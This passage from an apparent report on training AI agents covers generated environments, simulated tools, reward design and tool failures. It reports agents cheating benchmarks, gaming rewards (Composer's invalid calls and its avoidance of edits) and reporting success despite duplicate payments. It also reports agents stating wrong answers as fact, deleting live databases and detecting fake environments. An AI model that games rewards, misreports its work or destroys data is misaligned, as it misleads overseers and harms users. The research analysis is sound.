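Another safeguard is to have different authors write the solution and the checker. *CUA-GYM* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) did this with AI agents to produce 32,112 training tasks for computer use. One agent builds the starting state and a finished example. A second agent writes the checker from the task description and can inspect the resulting states, but has no access to the first agent's scripts. If one agent did both jobs, the checker would tend to test whether someone had followed that agent's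 own construction steps.

The pipeline accepts a checker only if it scores the starting state 0 and the finished state 1. It also scans the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as awarding points for a file's existence without checking its contents, or returning a fixed score. The two agents get up to five rounds to agree. Votes by several language models then removed about 3,100 of the accepted tasks, and trial runs by a strong agent removed another 1,278, so roughly one in eight tasks that both agents had accepted was faulty, too easy or too hard to use.

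Training on these tasks raised a 35B model's score on OSWorld-Verified from 54.5% to 62.1%, but Wang and colleagues did not train a second model on tasks from a single author, so they did not measure the benefit of the separation. The rule about the starting state prevents an idle agent from earning any reward. It also excludes every task in which the right response is to change nothing, so a model can't learn from this dataset when to refuse. As with the similar tests in *Anchor*, a checker can score both states correctly and still accept a finished task in which the agent made an extra change.

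Developers also have to test the repair, and replaying the old exploit isn't enough. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, audited 3,810 passing runs, mostly on coding tasks, and repaired some of the tasks. One repair blocked the recorded exploit but left the protected information available by another route. The team now has agents attempt each repaired task from scratch and audits the new passes. In three case studies, no attempt against the final repairs reached the protected information, and every pass was legitimate.

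A task that is safe to use with one model may not be safe with the next, so checking tasks for cheating takes new runs and new judgments, probably more than once. On SWE-Bench Pro, Luo and colleagues found confirmed cheating in 24% of the tasks they compared for Claude Opus 4.7, 73% for the later Claude Fable 5, and 11% for Fable 5.1. The test conditions differed somewhat between models, which may explain part of the change.

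## The case for simulated tools and generated environments

Training a model on real bank accounts and inboxes risks damage and is often impractical. Many real services offer no interface for programs, and few would allow thousands of attempts that all have to start from the same data. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, ran 1,024 attempts at every training step, each on its own copy of the software.

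Building sandboxes by hand takes a long time. AppWorld took 14 months and about 100,000 lines of code, according to *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026). τ²-bench has only three environments. A model trained on so few may learn their quirks instead of how to use tools. When Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 10 environments, its test scores dropped sharply. Training on 100 environments improved them, and training on 526 improved them further.

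Supporters of simulation therefore want to generate the effects of tool calls in bulk, and language models can do this in two ways. A model can write the software and its database before training, so that the agent practises on an ordinary program. Or a model can simulate the tool during training, reading each call and making up a plausible result.

### How Agent World Model builds an environment

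Agent World Model, the system that Wang and colleagues built, takes the first approach. GPT-5 does the writing, starting from the names of 100 popular websites:

1. **Scenario.** GPT-5 expands the list to 1,000 descriptions of apps and websites. Filters remove near-duplicates and services that mostly display information, such as news sites.
2. **Tasks.** It writes ten requests for each scenario, such as moving the 3 pm review with Dana to 4 pm.
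3. **Database.** It designs the tables that these tasks need and fills them with sample records that make every task possible. The calendar has to contain a review with Dana at 3 pm.
4. **Tools.** It writes the tools' schemas, then the Python code behind them. The average environment has 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code.
5. **Checking code.** For each task, it writes a function that compares the database before and after an attempt and lists the relevant changes.

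The pipeline runs each piece of code as soon as GPT-5 writes it. If the code fails, GPT-5 gets the error message and tries again, up to five times. The whole process costs about $57 per 100 environments.

GPT-5 sets the reward based on the checking code's report and the record of the attempt. It gives 1 for a completed task, 0.1 for a partly completed one and 0 otherwise. A malformed call, or a call to a tool that doesn't exist, ends the attempt at once with a reward of −1.

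Even a system designed to reward effects penalises format errors. Without this penalty, the rate of format errors was still above 20% after 50 training steps, and task completion levelled off below 40%. With it, format errors soon became rare and attempts took 27% less time.

### Results on unfamiliar tasks

Wang and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on 526 of the environments and tested them on three benchmarks not used in training. MCP-Universe, the hardest, uses real servers for things like maps and financial data. The table gives overall scores in percent, including those of models trained with EnvScaler, a similar system.

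| Model and training | BFCL | τ²-bench | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, no extra training | 54.9 | 15.8 | 6.2 |
| 4B, EnvScaler | 54.1 | 29.0 | 4.5 |
| 4B, Agent World Model | 64.5 | 22.6 | 6.7 |
| 8B, no extra training | 53.8 | 26.4 | 6.7 |
| 8B, EnvScaler | 36.8 | 39.4 | 5.6 |
| 8B, Agent World Model | 65.9 | 33.5 | 11.2 |
| 14B, no extra training | 61.3 | 36.7 | 8.4 |
| 14B, Agent World Model | 70.2 | 39.0 | 12.3 |

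Agent World Model improved every score, though the 4B model's gain on MCP-Universe amounts to one task out of 179. The large gains on BFCL are less impressive than they look because the 8B model rose from 59.6% to 80.4% on the standard single-turn tests but only from 43.9% to 45.0% on the multi-turn ones, which are closer to the skills the environments were meant to train. The test set-up may also have helped, since models had to reach every tool through two general ones, `list_tools` and `call_tool`, and Agent World Model had trained its models to do that. The same set-up could explain some of EnvScaler's poor results on BFCL.

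EnvScaler did better than Agent World Model on τ²-bench at both sizes. Wang and colleagues suspect that the tasks EnvScaler started from overlap with the benchmark. But EnvScaler's training also included conversations with a simulated user, which τ²-bench requires and Agent World Model leaves out, and this could explain the difference without any overlap.

### Bugs in generated software

Generated environments contain bugs when nobody reviews their code. Wang and colleagues had two language models inspect 100 of their environments, and one found bugs in 74% of them and the other in 83%. Most bugs affected only a few tools or unusual inputs, but they made 12% to 14% of tasks impossible. The same models classified about half of the tasks in EnvScaler's environments as impossible. During training, about 4% of attempts ran into an error in the environment.

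These bugs are the reason for adding a judge. In one example, a fault in the environment left the database unchanged after the agent tried to create a routine. The checking code required a change and would have failed the attempt, but the record showed that the agent had succeeded. In another, a tool error led the agent to create a duplicate event and add a session to the wrong one. Every later call worked, so a judge reading only the record could have passed the attempt, but the database showed that the right event hadn't changed.

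The judge also introduces errors. When GPT-5.1 judged 100 attempts five times each, the five verdicts were not all the same for 9% of the attempts. Wang and colleagues measured how consistent the verdicts were, which doesn't establish how often they were right.

### Fewer environments, built differently

Song, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvScaler*, built 191 environments and put more effort into testing them. They began with existing collections of tasks and had a model infer what software each task would need. Another model wrote the software, and a testing agent then made 100 calls to it, including some that should fail. After each call, a checking agent inspected the code, the result and the change in the data. They discarded environments that passed fewer than 85% of these checks. Each environment costs roughly $1, about three-quarters of which goes to testing.

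The reward depends only on the final state. A model breaks each task into conditions and writes a function to check each one, and the agent's reward is the fraction of functions that return true. As with AppWorld's unit tests, an unrequested change doesn't lower the reward unless one of the functions checks for it.

On BFCL's multi-turn tests, training with this reward alone raised Qwen3-8B's score from 28.9% to 37.6%. Fine-tuning on a larger model's attempts before using the reward raised it to 41.9%. A 1.7B model gained only 2.4 points from the reward alone, which fits the earlier evidence that a model has to succeed fairly often before it can learn from outcomes.

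*EnvFactory* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses just 85 environments with 842 tools. A search agent looks for documentation of real online services, and a coding agent builds working imitations with their own databases. A third agent tests whether each call changes the data correctly. Synthetic requests tend to read like lists of instructions, so the researchers rewrote the training requests to be vaguer, as real users' requests often are. They report that training on 2,575 examples raised scores by up to 15 points on BFCL and 8.6 on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of real tool servers.

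The choice of environments matters as well as the number. In *EnvSched*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained models on 51 of EnvScaler's environments. They filled half of each batch with tasks where they expected rewards to vary between attempts, and the other half with tasks from environments the model had rarely seen. After 40 training steps, Qwen3-8B scored 37.7% on BFCL's multi-turn tests, compared with 33.9% after 200 steps on randomly chosen tasks. With a 4B model, either criterion alone worked less well than both together.

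### Live tools with a reward for calls

*Synthesize and Reward* is one of the systems that reward calls even though they have tools to run them. It trains on 20 tool servers, including a bank, a calendar and a file system, with 343 tools in total. The servers are "live" in that calls run and change stored data, but the developers built them for training, and the bank holds no real money. Before writing a request, the pipeline looks up which accounts or devices exist, so that the request mentions only those.

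None of the reward's five parts depends on the final state. The reward gives credit for valid calls and for matching tool names and values. It also measures whether the agent covers the reference steps in the right order and whether it makes too many calls. To count as covering a step, a call needs the right argument names but not the right values. A transfer to the wrong account can therefore earn full credit for coverage and lose only the smaller bonus for matching values.

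The penalty for extra calls allows some exploration. If the reference solution has n calls, the agent can make

$$B = n + \lceil 0.5\,n \rceil$$

calls before losing any reward, so a four-call task has a budget of six. Removing this flexible budget, or the reward for tool names, cost about 9 points in total across three benchmarks. On BFCL's multi-turn tests, the full reward improved Qwen3-4B by 10.2 points but Qwen3-8B by only 0.9 and IBM's Granite-4.1-8B by 0.1. All four models that the developers trained improved on τ²-bench, by 3.5 to 6.8 points.

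### When a language model plays the tool

The other approach needs no working software. ToolEmu, an early example from 2023, used a language model to simulate tools so that researchers could test agents for risky actions without building the tools or causing real harm. It tested agents but didn't train them.

Chuang and colleagues, who work at PayPal, turned the idea into a way to score and train agents. They call it proxy-state evaluation, because a language model's estimate of the database takes the place of a real one. Suppose a customer wants to add $100 to an account balance:

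1. The developers write a scenario with the customer's goal, the starting balance, the available funding sources and the expected final state.
2. One model plays the customer. When the agent calls a tool, another model answers as the tool, using the facts in the scenario and the current estimate of the state.
3. A third model, the state tracker, reads the whole conversation so far and writes down the new state. The balance rises only if the tool reported success.
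4. At the end, a judge compares the estimated state and the agent's messages with what the scenario expects.

The tracker rereads everything each time because updating its previous estimate could let errors build up. The simulated tools rely on this estimate, so their accuracy still depends on how good the tracker's model is. They invented unsupported information in 1.3% of conversations with the default tracker and 3.6% with GPT-4o as the tracker.

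Chuang and colleagues report that people agreed with the judges more than 90% of the time. On a stricter measure in their appendix, which covers 50 conversations, two experts and the judge all agreed 82.7% of the time on whether the agent had reached the goal. The two figures can both be true because the stricter one also counts disagreements between the experts. In a separate check of 50 estimated states from the middle of conversations, people judged 92% correct, but there was no real database to compare the estimates with.

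The choice of judge also affects the scores. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge, all five models scored 5 to 12 points lower. Fine-tuning a 30B model on GPT-5's successful attempts raised its success rate on new scenarios from 65.6% to 77.3% with the original judge and from 53.8% to 71.9% with Gemini. Fine-tuning on the model's own successful attempts added only 1.5 points.

The agent in this system sends requests to the account and shopping tools in ordinary English, and the simulated tool interprets them. The agent never has to put an event identifier in the right field, so the training offers little practice in writing precise calls, a limit that matters when comparing form with effect.

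In *SynthTools*, Castellani, Ye and colleagues (2025) used language models to create and simulate 73,883 tools in 6,800 environments. Qwen3 models trained on attempts made in these environments improved on several benchmarks, including some with real tools.

### A system that uses both

*ASTRA* (2026) uses a language model to imitate tools for fine-tuning, and generated code for reinforcement learning. Its developers collected documentation for 19,036 tools. They called the real tool if it was already running somewhere, and otherwise had a language model imitate it from the documentation. To prepare the agent for timeouts and unavailable services, they made 20% of the imitated calls fail.

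For reinforcement learning, they wanted results that a program could check. They broke questions into smaller ones with known answers and had a model write a Python tool for most of these steps. If a job has n steps and the agent solves s of them with c calls, its reward is roughly

$$\frac{2s}{n + c}$$

An agent that solves three of four steps with six calls earns 0.6, while one that solves all four with four calls earns 1. The reward mostly measures whether the agent found the right information, since the tools return answers. Together, the two stages raised a 32B model's score on BFCL's multi-turn tests from 49.6% to 64.3%.

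### Training the agent to predict the result

An agent that can predict what a tool call will do can discard a bad call before running it. Guo, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues (*World Modelling Improves Language Model Agents*, 2025) trained a Cohere model for this with a method called DyMo. Using logs of earlier calls, the model learned to write calls and to predict the messages they would return. Reinforcement learning then trained both skills further.

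After fine-tuning, the model predicted outcomes correctly 93.6% of the time, compared with 71% for always guessing the more common outcome. Learning to predict also made it better at acting. Its score for not calling unsuitable tools rose from 58% to 76% after fine-tuning. The final model, trained with prediction in both stages, scored 86.7% on BFCL's single-turn tests, compared with 80.2% for a model that never learned to predict.

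After training the model, Guo and colleagues had it write several calls, predict the result of each and choose the one most likely to succeed. Choosing among 64 candidates instead of one raised accuracy from 84.3% to 88.4%, without running any of the rejected calls. When the model could also decline if no candidate looked good enough, it declined 13% of requests and got about 94.5% of the rest right.

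DyMo's "state" is much simpler than a database, though. The model predicts BFCL's message that a call passed or failed, and the tests cover only single-turn requests. Its predictions of failure also became unreliable as training went on, because it made fewer mistakes to learn from.

### What laboratories report

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a pipeline much like Agent World Model's. An agent collects data from the internet, writes tools for it and creates a task with a solution and a checking function. The solution may use only those tools, so an agent could solve the task the same way. The pipeline then gradually makes the task harder. DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments.

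These tasks made up about 5% of the agent tasks DeepSeek used. For search and coding, it used real tools, which can do little damage. In its published example of a generated task, the agent plans a three-day trip under complicated budget rules, and the checker tests the plan it submits. The agent looks up hotels and restaurants but doesn't book anything, so it makes no changes that could go wrong.

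Meituan's *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a method that comes closer to rewarding effects. The company generated tools and databases in 33 domains and kept only the attempts that reached the right final state. It then excluded failed calls and format errors within those attempts from training.

Researchers also draw on real data to generate environments. *Agent-World* (2026) fills its databases with information that agents collect from real sources, then tests the tools built on them. According to the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), other projects generate whole websites for agents to practise on.

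### Comparing the two approaches

| | Generated software | A model as the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | About $1 or less to build an environment, then ordinary computing | Little to build, but every tool call needs a model |
| Consistency | The same call on the same data normally gives the same result, bugs included | Results can vary or contradict earlier ones |
| Coverage | Works best for services with structured records | Any tool that someone can describe |
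| Source of the reward | Code can read the database | A judge has to rely on an estimated state |

Building the software is now a minor expense. All 191 of EnvScaler's environments would cost about $200 at the reported rate, plus about 6 cents per task. By comparison, a 200-step training run like those in *EnvSched* takes more than three days for a 4B model, at 25 minutes per step. Using a model as the tool does have an advantage in coverage, since Song and colleagues say EnvScaler offers little support for open-ended services such as web search.

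Wang and colleagues compared the approaches directly by training models on the same tasks and tools, with GPT-5 simulating the tools. They also tested different ways to set the reward in their generated software. The table gives overall percentage scores for the 4B, 8B and 14B models, in that order.

| Training | BFCL | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 plays the tools | 55.5, 52.5, 67.7 | 13.7, 31.3, 31.4 |
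| Generated software, judge reads only the attempt | 51.9, 55.5, 65.4 | 15.7, 26.4, 31.0 |
| Generated software, checking code alone | 55.7, 60.0, 65.0 | 14.9, 29.6, 29.5 |
| Generated software, judge and checking code | 64.5, 65.9, 70.2 | 22.6, 33.5, 39.0 |

Generated software beat GPT-5 simulating the tools in every column, but only when the judge could also see what had changed in the database. When the judge read only the attempt, generated software did no better overall than GPT-5. The advantage of real code therefore seems to come less from consistent tool results than from the evidence it provides for the reward. Using code alone to check the result wasn't enough either, probably because of the bugs. A final-state reward depends on the generated software working correctly, so a developer who can't review a thousand environments by hand may still need a judge.

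## Whether simulated effects match real ones

Even bug-free generated software can differ from the service it imitates. In a typical sandbox, a tool runs each call exactly once, reports the result accurately and works the same way throughout training. Real services lose replies, return incomplete data and change their tools. An agent that has learned to leave a sandbox in the right state can still produce the wrong effect where the real service behaves differently.

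### Results that look normal but are wrong

A silent failure is a tool result that looks normal but is wrong, or that reports an effect that didn't happen. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, compared how agents respond to silent failures and to open errors. Six models attempted 24 of BFCL's multi-turn tasks in 1,920 trials, most of which included one planted fault. The fault was a timeout, a tool that disappeared, a renamed argument, or a plausible wrong value, such as a number shifted by 20% to 60% or a list with an item missing. In some trials the agent never triggered the fault, which left 1,694 to analyse.

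| What the tool returned | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| An error message | 91.3% |
| A well-formed wrong value | 58.8% |
| A correct result | 26.8% |

The last row is a false alarm rate, so the 58.8% probably includes some lucky guesses. If agents guess that a value is wrong equally often whether or not it is, they noticed only about 44% of the wrong values. The figures are approximate, because a language model judged each response from what the agent wrote, and its judgments matched a human's on 86% of a sample. Telling two of the models to check every result made no measurable difference.

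Wrong values had little effect on the stored data. Trials with a wrong value ended in the same state as a fault-free run of the same task 60.4% of the time, compared with 63.3% for two fault-free runs. Kraishan's explanation is that a wrong value the agent only reads changes what it tells the user but not what it does to the data. A final-state reward would therefore seldom penalise an agent for failing to notice a wrong value.

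Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, graded the agents' answers instead. They gave four models real files, small databases and a local web server, and made the tools fail in nine ways. Across 2,100 runs with a planned fault, each model answered correctly in 19% to 68% of its runs and stated a wrong answer as fact in 6% to 26%. Incomplete data did the most harm, with agents giving confident wrong answers in 38% of those runs, compared with 15% when the system denied them permission to read a file. One agent received half of the rows and reported total revenue of $32,000 "across all rows", when the true total was $48,750.

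The two studies seem to disagree about whether reasoning helps. Kraishan found that reasoning models detected problems less often than ordinary models from the same families, by 9.3 percentage points. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped models from writing out their reasoning, confident wrong answers rose from 17% to 26%. The second experiment isolates the effect of reasoning better because it compares each model with itself, while reasoning models also differ from ordinary models in their training.

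Real tools also fail silently. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, audited ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools for agents, and confirmed 91 silent failures in 15 tools. They tested for faults they already suspected, so the 91 failures in 198 test cases don't measure how often ordinary requests fail. Of these failures, 52 arose in the interface that a database offers to programs and 25 in the wrapper that connects this interface to the agent. One database's interface left out the organism for a biological model, although the database's website showed it. A developer who imitates that database from its documentation would probably include the organism, and an agent trained on the imitation would never encounter the gap.

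### Warning the agent about suspect results

In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) tested a remedy that leaves the model unchanged. Their program examines records of normal tool use and looks for rules that always hold, such as a price being positive or a result repeating the identifier in the request. It then checks every new result against these rules. If a result breaks one, the program adds a note that names the problem and lists other tools the agent could try. The agent still gets the original result and can ignore the note.

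On 80 difficult tasks with silent failures, the notes raised the completion rate of four models from 10.9% to 28.1%. On τ-bench's retail tasks, two models gained 14 and 12 points. In a separate experiment, notes without the list of tools had no effect, and restoring the list added 11.4 points. Apparently, the agents needed to know what else they could try more than they needed to know what had gone wrong.

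The monitor misses faults that its rules don't cover. Panthi and Abdelfattah also planted faults modelled on real incidents and written by someone who hadn't seen the rules. The monitor caught about 46% of these, and only 22% of those hidden inside plausible text. Task completion didn't improve, partly because most runs succeeded despite the fault. The wrong value spread to later steps in about a fifth of the runs where the researchers could trace it, and about two-thirds of those runs still passed the benchmark's check.

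Kaynar and colleagues used a stronger model, supported by program checks, to supervise their agents. This reduced confident wrong answers from 17.3% to 10.8% overall, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% when the data was incomplete. The supervisor started reviewing an agent's steps only after an error appeared, and incomplete data usually caused no error.

Neither study trained a model to notice silent failures. Developers could plant such failures in a training sandbox, but they would also have to score the agent's answer, as τ-bench does with its text requirement. ASTRA's developers did plant failures, but these imitated timeouts and unavailable services, and agents already notice more than nine in ten of those.

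### When a call times out

A timeout leaves the agent unsure whether its call had any effect. Suppose it sends a payment and gets no reply within 30 seconds. *RetryBench* (2026) describes three possibilities: the call failed before it ran, it is still running, or it finished but a later lookup doesn't show it. The table shows how many payments result from different responses to the timeout. An idempotency key is a label that lets the service recognise a repeated request.

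| What the agent does next | The call never ran | It ran, but the reply got lost | It is still running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sends the call again at once | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Looks for the payment and sends again if it finds none | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Sends the call again with its original idempotency key | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If timed-out calls never run in the sandbox, only the first column applies. The last three responses then all earn full reward, and if the reward also favours short attempts, resending immediately earns more than checking first. Training could therefore teach the agent to make duplicate payments in real use, even though no duplicate ever appeared in the sandbox.

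*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how agents handle these cases. The study simulated six services and twelve kinds of fault, and ran nine models for a total of 25,930 attempts. Li graded the attempts from a ledger, a permanent list of every effect, including those the agent later reversed.

When told to do everything exactly once, the six strongest models made duplicates in 0.5% of attempts where the call had run but the reply was lost. They usually checked whether the call had run before trying again. When the original call was still running, checking didn't help, and they made duplicates in 56% of attempts. The rate was 74% when the network delivered the same request twice. In that case, the agent gets an ordinary success message and has no reason to check.

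Li also proves that an agent can't solve the middle problem by lookups alone. Suppose a payment without a key times out at time t₀, and the agent's strategy always completes the task by t₀ + T if the call never ran. In that case, the agent must resend the payment before t₀ + T. Now suppose the original call is still running and takes effect only after t₀ + T. Every lookup until then gives the same result as if the call had never run, so the agent resends the payment at the same moment, and both payments go through.

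The agent can avoid this only if it knows the longest time a call can take. If that limit is Δ and new records take up to λ to appear in a lookup, it has to wait until

$$t_0 + \Delta + \lambda$$

before it looks. Few services publish such a limit. Li tried delays between 40 seconds and two hours, and found that a rule to wait up to an hour still produced duplicates in 16% of attempts.

Letting models look up past writes could lead to more duplicates. For writes without keys, the strongest models made duplicates in 28% to 31% of attempts when they could look up the result, compared with 13% when they couldn't. They trusted lookup results that were out of date, whereas without a lookup they usually asked a simulated human operator, who knew what had happened.

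The user would rarely learn about the mistake. In the main experiment, the agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the attempts that produced a duplicate.

### How an idempotency key prevents duplicates

The agent, or the software around it, attaches a key to its first request, and the service stores the key with the result. If the same key arrives again, the service returns the stored result instead of repeating the action.

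The sender has to use the same key for a retry but a new one for a separate request. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes it as

$$k = \operatorname{hash}(\text{agent},\ \text{type of action},\ \text{content},\ \text{time period})$$

Including the time period in the key allows the agent to make an identical payment next month, but a retry just after a new period starts gets a different key. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) instead computes the key from selected arguments and has the service recognise repeats for 24 hours by default. A user who wants two identical tickets on the same day could then get only one, unless the selected arguments differ.

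In Li's original set-up, eleven kinds of write needed a key, but only two accepted one. When Li made all eleven accept keys, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The models supplied a key in 98% of attempts without being trained to. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the end.

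Better tools may help more than a better reward in preventing duplicate actions. A developer who also wants to train the model needs a sandbox that simulates slow calls and lost replies, and a reward that counts effects as they happen. If an agent charges a customer twice and then refunds one payment, the final balance can be correct even though the customer was overcharged for a while.

### Effects that no table records

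A database can record that the agent sent Dana a message, but not that she cancelled a train booking because of it. The sandbox also resets after every attempt, so if the agent deletes the whole calendar, the next attempt starts with it restored.

In Li's tests, agents took no extra care with actions they couldn't undo. After a timeout or an unclear error, they repeated irreversible actions (emails and comments) without checking first in 9.6% of cases, compared with 6.3% for reversible actions. The difference could be due to chance, but extra care would have made the rate for irreversible actions lower.

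Agents have also deleted live data. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a working database for a test one and destroyed it, according to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian site SecurityLab. (The title, "The database is destroyed. I am to blame," quotes the agent's message to the developer.) Backups saved only part of the data. In April, an agent in the code editor Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026). *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) identifies the company as PocketOS and reports that the agent deleted the backups too.

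These press reports don't establish that any training reward caused the deletions, and both agents evidently had enough access to do the damage. The July case still illustrates a limit of sandboxes. If every database in training is disposable, the agent gets no practice telling a live one from a test copy.

Not every such story is reliable. In October 2026, the Swedish broadcaster TV4 denied reports that an AI agent had deleted the edited footage of a reality series (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*).

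### Tools that change after training

Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Stay Still*, built a benchmark in which the tools change from one version to the next. They started with an online shop that had 51 tools, added new functions, then added shortcuts that replaced several calls with one, and finally removed some tools. They repeated this in different ways to produce 200 versions of the shop and 3,000 tasks. The table compares the original shop with the versions after the removal. Success is the share of a task's stages that the agent completed.

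| Model | Success, original | Success, after removal | Calls per task, original | Calls per task, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 56% | 45% | 8.1 | 20.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 37% | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53% | 46% | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 59% | 36% | 9.5 | 7.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43% | 45% | 3.6 | 3.9 |

Success fell for four of the five models. GPT-5 made more than twice as many calls as before, and Li and colleagues found that it kept retrying tools that no longer worked. The comparison isn't exact, because each version had new tasks and the final versions also included the added functions and shortcuts. GPT-5's success rate had reached 77% just before the tools were removed, so losing them probably lowered it by more than the table suggests.

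Li and colleagues gave the models records or summaries of work in earlier versions of the shop. Most models then made fewer calls but completed no more tasks, and some completed fewer. A model trained in an old version of a service might have the same trouble, but this experiment changed only what the models could read, not their training.

Some changes to a tool matter much less than others. When Kraishan renamed an argument, the agent got an error message, and 59.2% of trials still ended in the same state as a fault-free run, close to the normal 63.3%. When a tool disappeared, the share fell to 39.9%. A change that alters what an argument means but leaves the schema intact could be worse than either, because it produces no error.

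### Learning from live use

Another problem with sandboxes is that a model can sometimes work out that it is running in a fake environment, according to Federico Cassano of Cursor in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*.

Cursor, the company behind the code editor, also trains its Composer model on real use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours in which they release a version of the model, turn users' responses into rewards, update the model, test it for regressions and release it again. The method produced modest gains in a comparison with real users, the setting that matters to Cursor. The model's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages were 3.13% less common.

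Live training also taught Composer to make invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. At first, the developers discarded any example with an invalid call, so such examples could not earn a negative reward. If success earns +1 and failure −1, a valid attempt with a 20% chance of success earns −0.6 on average. Training therefore discourages the valid attempt, while an invalid call is not penalized. The developers solved this by counting invalid calls as failures.

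The model's second habit was to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward depended on its edits, so the model wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until the developers noticed and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in live use, because real users complain when the work isn't done. A benchmark just records a higher score. Relying on complaints works best for mistakes that users notice. If an agent pays a bill twice and reports success, the user may not complain until the bank statement arrives, long after a five-hour update cycle has ended.

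Mistakes in code are also fairly easy to correct, since a programmer can review an edit and undo it. A company that trained a payment agent this way would be testing unfinished versions with its customers' money. It also couldn't easily collect the repeated attempts at one task that GRPO requires, since a customer needs to pay each bill only once.

### How closely a sandbox has to match

Defenders of simulation reply that a sandbox only has to match the real service for the requests a task involves. If the task is to move a meeting, a fake calendar can leave out video calls and holiday settings. Jackson and colleagues write that simulated coding environments have "worked very well" and that users are much harder to simulate than computers. Models trained in Agent World Model's generated software also did somewhat better on real tool servers.

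Li's study supports the defenders in another way, because all of its slow payments and lost replies happened in a simulator. Developers can reproduce these problems once they know about them, and can do the same with incomplete results or tools that change between versions.

Simulators can fall short because the agent, not the developer, decides which requests to make during a task. Kaynar and colleagues made some files unreadable and, in one experiment, let the agents change the files' permissions. DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers rose from 10% to 82%, while an 8B Llama model's rose only from 0% to 4%. A simulator that stores files as entries in a Python dictionary has no permissions to change, so DeepSeek's solution would have failed there. The same simulator would have been accurate enough for the Llama model, which hardly ever made the repair work. As models improve, they try more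 things, so a sandbox that was realistic enough for one model may not be for the next.
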